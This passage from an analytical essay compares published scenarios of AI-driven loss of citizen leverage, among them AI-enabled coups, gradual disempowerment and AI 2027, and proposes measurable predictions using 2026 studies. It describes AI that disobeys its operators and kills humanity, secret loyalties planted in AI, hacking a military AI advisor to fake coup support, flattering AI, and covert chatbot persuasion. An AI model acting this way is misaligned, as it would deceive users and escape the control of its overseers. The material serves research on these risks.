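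They are also fairly easy to buy off or remove. Drago and Laine list the personal benefits that technology companies have given scarce programmers: large salaries, stock options, free gourmet meals and a laundry service. When OpenBrain pushes out employees who sympathise with AI safety, the project loses little because AI already does much of the work. Davidson and colleagues imagine a gentler version in which engineers ask for ethical limits on an AI system, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system later obeys unethical but legal orders that make a coup possible.

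### Soldiers and police

Soldiers have more direct power than anyone else on the list, but plotters do not need to replace or win over all of them. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Plotters might not even need robots to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues describe an army in which most officers get strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack the system so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Singh's account of coups, officers join whichever side they expect the others to join, so this plan could work even while the army still needed every soldier.

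Soldiers have often used their power against the public. Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. Still, some soldiers will refuse an order to shoot.

Soldiers also become cheaper to buy off as their numbers fall. A ruler with $10 billion a year to spend on loyalty could give each soldier in an army of a million an extra $10,000. If automation left only 20,000 soldiers, each could get $500,000. The same arithmetic applies to police, engineers and any other shrinking group.

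Drago and Laine are less sure that automated armies make coups easier. Fewer people would have to agree to an order, but software could also enforce limits on who may give orders, and do so more strictly than custom does now. The effect depends on who writes those limits and who can change them.

### Senior officials and judges

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, even if he isn't the cleverest person in it. This gives officials and judges leverage as long as the president needs them to make his orders look lawful, and as long as other people act on their decisions.

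Judges have a clearer duty than AI staff or soldiers to use their leverage for everyone. A judge who protects an election, for example, protects all the voters. But judges can enforce only the rights that exist, and in most countries no law entitles people to a share of the income from AI.

Officials can also make themselves easier to replace by leaving. In one of the scenarios in "AI-Enabled Coups", a popular president announces that AI loyal to him will work throughout the executive branch. Some officials resign in protest. He replaces human staff with AI anyway, and judges allow it under pressure from him. Officials who stay and refuse particular orders are harder to bypass, especially in an electoral commission or a court. But governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a president could investigate every judge or official who opposed him,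 and enforce minor rules against them that are not enforced against anyone else.

Those who stay may come to rely on the AI they are supposed to check. In *AI 2027*, senior officials and members of Congress with access to Agent-5 soon talk to it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare losing Agent-5 to losing both a laptop and a best friend. In Emerson's terms, the officials depend on OpenBrain more than it depends on them, even though they can legally shut it down.

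### Manual and chip-factory workers

Manual workers have perhaps the most ordinary kind of leverage, since firms cannot build data centres or robot factories without them until robots improve. They would probably use it mainly to raise their own pay. They might also use it to help other people, because many of their relatives would have lost office jobs, but tradespeople such as plumbers have rarely gone on strike over other people's pensions.

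Manual workers may be easier to replace than one would expect from their numbers. Drago and Laine expect displaced office staff to look for manual jobs, which would make manual workers less scarce. In *AI 2027*, AI guides workers through every detail of construction using phones and smart glasses, so newcomers need less training. Its factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour now and could cost less than $1 after mass production. If such a robot can do a worker's job, the worker cannot demand an hourly wage much higher than the robot's running cost.

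Chip-factory workers look more like the close-knit profession in the first section's worked example, which can win a concession alone. A few thousand specialists would be hard to replace. But a strike would stop only the supply of new chips. Data centres would keep running on the ones they had, so the strike would hurt most in a close race, when a few months matter. Most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, whose engineers have little reason to strike on behalf of American voters. If they did, the American government would have a strong reason to build factories elsewhere.

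### Consumers and voters

Drago and Laine expect companies to rely on ordinary people as customers only briefly, because people who live on wages lose their spending power soon after they lose their jobs. The surviving companies could sell land, energy, chips and robots to one another and to governments, and make whatever rich owners want, perhaps including a colony on Mars. A state dividend would keep people spending, but whoever controlled it would also control people's leverage as customers.

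Of these groups, only voters have nearly the same interests as everyone else, at least within one country. Nobody can replace them, but a ruler can offer them money, influence what they believe or ignore the election result. They can stop him only with help from officials, judges and soldiers, who have far more power to do so but are easier to buy off. Protecting the independence of those three groups therefore seems more useful than hoping that AI researchers or chip workers will act for the public.

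### The speed of AI progress

Five assumptions explain most of the disagreement between the accounts, and changing one of them is often enough to turn one account into another.

If the step from automated programming to superintelligence in *AI 2027* took ten years instead of nine months, and nothing else changed, Americans would vote in five federal elections in that time, and Congress could act on the leaked memo. But the AI would still have aims of its own, and firms and ministries would still come to rely on it a little at a time. The scenario would look much more like gradual disempowerment.

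If the intelligence curse happened much faster, firms would have no long period in which they merely stopped hiring graduates. The first company to automate research might then have AI far better than anyone else's, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup.

*AI 2040* is largely a proposal to change this assumption. The Centre for Future Generations also made it one of the two main variables separating its five scenarios, which differ on whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how fast people adopt AI, but if adoption also took only a few years, their view would differ little from the intelligence curse.

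### How soon robots follow software

In Laine's scenario, manual workers keep their leverage about five years longer than office workers. If robots arrived together with the software, plumbers and builders would lose their leverage at the same time as accountants, and the intelligence curse would begin almost everywhere at once.

The late arrival of robots would also have a drawback. According to modelling that Drago and Laine cite, the economy would grow fast enough to fund a generous basic income only once general-purpose robots existed. Until then, manual workers could bargain for higher pay while the state struggled to support people who had lost office jobs.

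If robots never caught up, the intelligence curse might end up closer to the world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Drago and Laine mention a version of a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which AI quickly takes over many tasks but people keep a fixed share of the rest. In that version, wages fall sharply and later recover. People could endure ten years of very low wages, but they would eventually regain some leverage.

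Slow robots would also rule out a private robot army, though not a coup by an elected leader who relied on software.

### Whether AI obeys its operators

If Agent-4 obeyed OpenBrain's leaders in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the decision to keep using it would not lead it to wipe out humanity on its own initiative. The Oversight Committee would probably end up in charge, as in the slowdown ending. Similarly, if the AI in gradual disempowerment were obedient, the outcome would be close to the intelligence curse, because owners and rulers would keep control while everyone else lost influence.

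A coup could happen either way, since a plotter might wrongly believe that his AI was loyal.

This assumption mostly determines who rules ordinary citizens after they have lost their leverage, and it may also determine whether they survive. But solving alignment would not by itself restore any of their leverage.

### How closely rivals follow the leader

If OpenBrain's American rivals had equally good AI throughout 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive would have no exclusive weapons and could not easily plant a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. The danger would shift to ordinary competition, in which every firm replaced its workers because the others did. Patel expects something like this. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outwit humanity. If he is right, a sudden takeover is less likely, but workers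 would still have to compete with those firms.

If one company in Laine's slow scenario were instead years ahead of the others, the families with robot licences might matter much less than the company that supplied the robots, and the scenario would resemble an AI-enabled coup.

Rivals that fall behind can also become useful allies for the public. In *AI 2027*, companies that realise they are losing ask for immediate regulation in July 2027 to slow OpenBrain, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the president's support. A few months earlier, they might have given the public some well-funded help.

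### Whether institutions hold without material backing

Drago and Laine give three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas made individuals matter more, economic growth made help affordable, and governments gained from having free, educated and productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to make help much easier to afford but to end what governments gain from having such citizens. They are unsure how it will affect Enlightenment ideas.

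If the ideas and the wealth are enough, the intelligence curse becomes Drago and Laine's best case, a richer and more unequal Norway. If they are not, the scenario in *AI 2040* could become the intelligence curse in the mid-2030s, because its citizens would depend on a dividend from a state that no longer needed their work.

Patel argues that leaders have power because people accept their authority, so a leader who broke the constitution might lose that power. Davidson and colleagues likewise think military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Both explanations rely on people who can withdraw their cooperation, so they give the optimists little support if the army is made up of machines, which would not need to think their commander legitimate.

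A commenter on Patel's essay made the related point that powerful people need others to work with them, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate with one another. Replacing people with AI can therefore weaken an institution even if nobody's beliefs change. Belief in democracy may still matter. It could survive for generations among judges, officers and voters, and an AI trained to respect the law could help protect it.

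This assumption matters most to how citizens fare once AI does nearly all the work, and it has the least historical evidence for or against it, because every democracy so far has needed its workers.

### Where the accounts change the inequality

In the first section's worked example, rulers concede when s (the share of essential work that needs citizens) × D (the loss if it all stopped) × q (the chance that people act together) exceeds C (the cost of conceding). The figures below are illustrative, and C stays at 12:

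| Account | What changes | Expected loss from refusing citizens | Do rulers concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | s = 0.8, D = 100, q = 0.3 | 24 | Yes |
| Intelligence curse, and Laine's scenario | s falls to 0.3 | 9 | No |
| AI 2027, race ending | q falls to 0.1 | 8 | No |
| AI-enabled coup | D falls to 40 | 9.6 | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | s = 0.6, D = 80, q = 0.24 | 11.5 | No |

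In the intelligence curse and Laine's scenario, citizens lose leverage mainly because they are needed less. In *AI 2027*, people still do most of the work when the important decisions are made, but secrecy keeps them from acting together in time, and comfort later gives them little reason to. Surveillance after a coup could also keep people from acting together.

A coup can also make citizens easier to ignore without taking away their jobs. If a ruler has loyal AI ready to run the power stations and hospitals during a strike, D falls even though people do as much work as before. They might not discover how little leverage they have until they strike.

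Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a large change in any one term. In the example, rulers would still concede if only s fell, which would leave an expected loss of 18, or if only D or only q fell, which would leave 19.2. They stop conceding only when all three fall together. This is one way to read the argument that weaker strikes, protests and elections might fail to protect one another.

*AI 2040* relies on the other side of the inequality. If s fell to 0.1 with the other figures at their starting values, the government would lose only 3 by refusing citizens, so it would pay the dividend only if AI made doing so feel very cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly expect s to stay high. Someone could accept their view of work and still worry about a coup, because a coup can lower D or q before s falls.

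### What the accounts share

In all the accounts, citizens' influence rests at least partly on somebody's need for them. The hopeful accounts either predict that this need will last or look for a substitute. Those that predict a loss of leverage agree that people can protect themselves more easily before it than after. Even in the coup scenarios, safeguards have to be in place before AI is good enough to help a plotter.

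This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the writers know and cite one another. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, reviewed early drafts for Drago and Laine, and their introduction links to both his paper and "AI-Enabled Coups". Treisman's findings on how democracies arose also suggest that the shared premise is open to dispute. If citizens owe more of their influence to ideas, habits and rulers' mistakes than these writers suppose, they may lose less of it when AI takes over their work.

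## What could be observed in the next few years to tell the accounts apart

An observation helps to decide between two accounts only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose someone considers the intelligence curse and the normal technology view equally likely. She thinks graduate hiring has a 90 percent chance of falling if the intelligence curse is right and a 70 percent chance if AI is normal technology. If hiring falls, her confidence in the intelligence curse should rise only from 50 to 56 percent, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) is about 0.56. A cut in spending per pupil while government revenue grows would be much stronger evidence. If she gives it a 40 percent chance under the intelligence curse and a 5 percent chance under normal technology, seeing it should raise her confidence from 50 to 89 percent.

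A fall in hiring of young workers therefore does little to tell the accounts apart. Pyramid replacement begins with such a fall, junior programmers struggle to find work in both *AI 2027* and *A History of the Future*, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to keep taking over tasks. Public anger, new bills in Congress and higher test scores also fit nearly every account.

### Predictions that the accounts do not share

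Each row below gives a prediction that most of the other accounts reject or don't make. The thresholds and most of the dates are illustrative, because few of the accounts give any.

| Account | What it predicts | What to measure | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Owners and officials stop overruling AI, though nobody has seized power | How often boards and ministries reject AI advice | 2035 |
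| The intelligence curse | Governments collect more and invest less in people | Spending per pupil relative to income per person, and corporate taxes above 25 percent of revenue | 2032 |
| AI-enabled coups | Armies need fewer people's consent while most citizens still have jobs | Uses of force that need no human sign-off, and whom military AI must obey | 2030 |
| AI 2027 | Companies' own AI pulls far ahead of what the public can use | More than six months between internal use and release | 2028 |
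| A History of the Future | Offices keep their staff but stop hiring, and manual workers become relatively scarce | Office hires per 100 staff, and plumbers' pay relative to accountants' | 2031 |
| AI 2040, if governments follow it | The US and China inspect each other's data centres | Share of AI chips that both countries' inspectors can check | End of 2029 |
| AI as normal technology | People keep roughly their share of a growing economy | Labour share within two points of its 2026 level | 2031 |
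| Citizens keep or gain leverage | Legislatures restrain AI companies against their wishes | Binding laws that the leading companies opposed, and penalties paid under them | End of 2028 |

The table has no row for the Centre for Future Generations because the Centre assigned no probabilities to its ten endings, and almost anything that happens would fit at least one of them.

Some of these measures could be misleading. Governments might keep paying for schools for years because parents vote, even if educated workers no longer brought in much tax. The tax measure works best in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. In other countries, income tax could shrink with no AI profits to tax instead, which would leave the state poor rather than making it something like an oil state.

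The gap between internal and released models is even harder to measure, because only the companies can see it. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public have any meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. Without a law that forces disclosure, the best evidence for or against *AI 2027* might come from a leak, as it does in the story.

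### Jobs and hiring

Three studies published between August and October 2026 followed young workers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records from ADP. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, combined French administrative records with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives its main figures. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys going back to 2006, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

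| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| What the study counted | People employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Latest data | June 2026 | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Jobs more exposed to AI | Down 11% | Down 28% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Jobs less exposed to AI | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

In the American figures, young people in exposed jobs are about 19 percent behind their peers (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent a year earlier. In Canada, however, hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said that tariffs and sharp changes in immigration made it hard to isolate any effect of AI. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

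None of the three found that AI had clearly reduced overall employment. French firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms do. Young French workers have also become less likely to leave permanent jobs. Contract endings fell 23 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 6 percent in the least exposed. People who are afraid to leave have less bargaining power, so workers could be losing leverage even while employment holds steady.

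Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the American gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that an earlier version of the study had misdiagnosed the problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now report that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it appeared before AI was widely used. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

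Their breakdown by experience is more useful for comparing the accounts. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment has risen among experienced people whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because they think unwritten knowledge slows automation. Drago and Laine expect later systems to take over the managers' work too. The intelligence curse becomes much more credible if the gap spreads to workers in their thirties and forties by about 2030, and the normal technology view becomes much more credible if it stays with the youngest. The Stanford team plans to update its main results every month.

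AI's abilities have changed far faster than employment. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent then, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

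That rise is some evidence against the view that AI would remain poor at whole projects. Employment has held steady so far, which is consistent with slow adoption but also with job losses that haven't happened yet.

Evidence for one account over another should appear in freelance work sooner than in office payrolls, because a client can stop ordering work without laying anyone off. If freelancers are still selling as much work at the end of 2027 as they do now, the argument that AI adoption will be slow will be much stronger.

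French firms' expectations fall between the accounts. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years but not to lower their prices significantly. If they save on labour without charging less, the money will go to their owners or their remaining staff, and changes in the labour share will show which group is gaining.

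### Persuasion and reliance

Several scenarios depend on AI changing what citizens want, through a slanted chatbot, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, or through social media, as in Kastner's story.

AI is persuasive when people listen to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one of them, AI and 56 elite debaters tried to change people's views on British policies in text conversations. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

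AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to testing the scenarios. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by only 1 point.

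This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a secretly slanted chatbot could easily win over a country, and it supports the reader's doubts about Kastner's story. But a one-point shift could still decide a close election, and a more capable model that people consulted about everything for years might have a larger effect than this one had on a single policy.

The 2026 midterms offer similar but weaker evidence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, but Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign sent voters texts from a chatbot. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted.

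Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, so the result does not measure the ads' effect. Tadepalli also sets aside AI that controls what a platform shows people, the method Kastner's chief executive relies on. Outsiders could test for such control only if platforms let them examine how posts are ranked.

People may also hand over their judgement without anyone trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief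 appeared in 0.048 percent.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three harms, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

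Users also rated the risky conversations higher than average. This supports one step in Davidson's strongest version of gradual disempowerment, where companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. The support is slight because the study looked at individuals, while the account is mainly about institutions. A better test would track over several years how often officials who use AI change what it recommends.

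### Congress, the White House and data centres

By December 2026 the US Congress had produced many proposals but no law to restrain the most advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that are more serious. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

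The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with some Republican support, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would therefore reveal the most about the gap between internal and released models.

Debate in Congress would not help tell the accounts apart, because it is consistent with all of them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, Congress issues subpoenas, but nearly everyone still dies. A binding law would be better evidence that citizens still have leverage, but it could take effect too late. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if it passed in January 2027, that would be mid-2028, near the end of the period in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the top human experts.

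The White House has acted sooner, mostly with the companies' agreement. AI executives signed their voluntary commitment there in late September, less than two weeks after ARI and the other campaign groups told the Senate that such promises were insufficient. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

That deadline is the earliest test of whether officials can get something from the companies. Who reads the audits will matter as much as whether they happen. If only the White House sees them, the companies will face a stronger president, but voters will know no more than before. Hashim and colleagues point out that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to releases into law. Citizens would gain more from such a law if it also let courts and Congress check the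 president's decisions.

Reuters reported that technology shares fell sharply in early November, partly because investors worried that the Democrats' midterm victory might slow the construction of data centres. Companies need land, electricity and permits for these buildings, so residents can withhold something valuable even if no AI company employs them. Most of the accounts overlook this leverage, which will amount to little if companies simply build in the next county. By 2028 it should be possible to see whether opponents have won concessions, such as a share of the income or a limit on what the companies do, or have only moved the construction elsewhere.

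### Who can refuse whom

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed about who decides what military AI may do. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either, and that a private contractor should not be able to veto military decisions. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

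This dispute bears most directly on the coup scenarios. A supplier refused a powerful customer, as a conscientious officer might refuse an order, and suffered for it. But OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which fits Davidson's doubt that a few competing companies could hold out against a head of state. Central Command nonetheless used Claude in its campaign against Iran, so the armed forces evidently could not replace it immediately. The department's argument has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic. Citizens need a public rule about human sign-off that binds both the supplier and the commander. If such rules have become weaker by 2030 while most people still have jobs, the coup account will look stronger than the intelligence curse.

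Employees are less able to refuse than companies are. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Associated Press that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that their safety concerns were not the reason. The researchers dispute this. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them, who believes that OpenAI punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluators at METR, although talking to them was part of his job.

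The episode resembles OpenBrain's removal of likely whistleblowers in *AI 2027*, but it is poor evidence for that scenario. Any company might dismiss people it thought had mishandled valuable secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which side is right. The evidence would be stronger if outside evaluators lost access during 2027 and other employees left after raising similar concerns. The public would then be relying on insiders who could no longer warn it.
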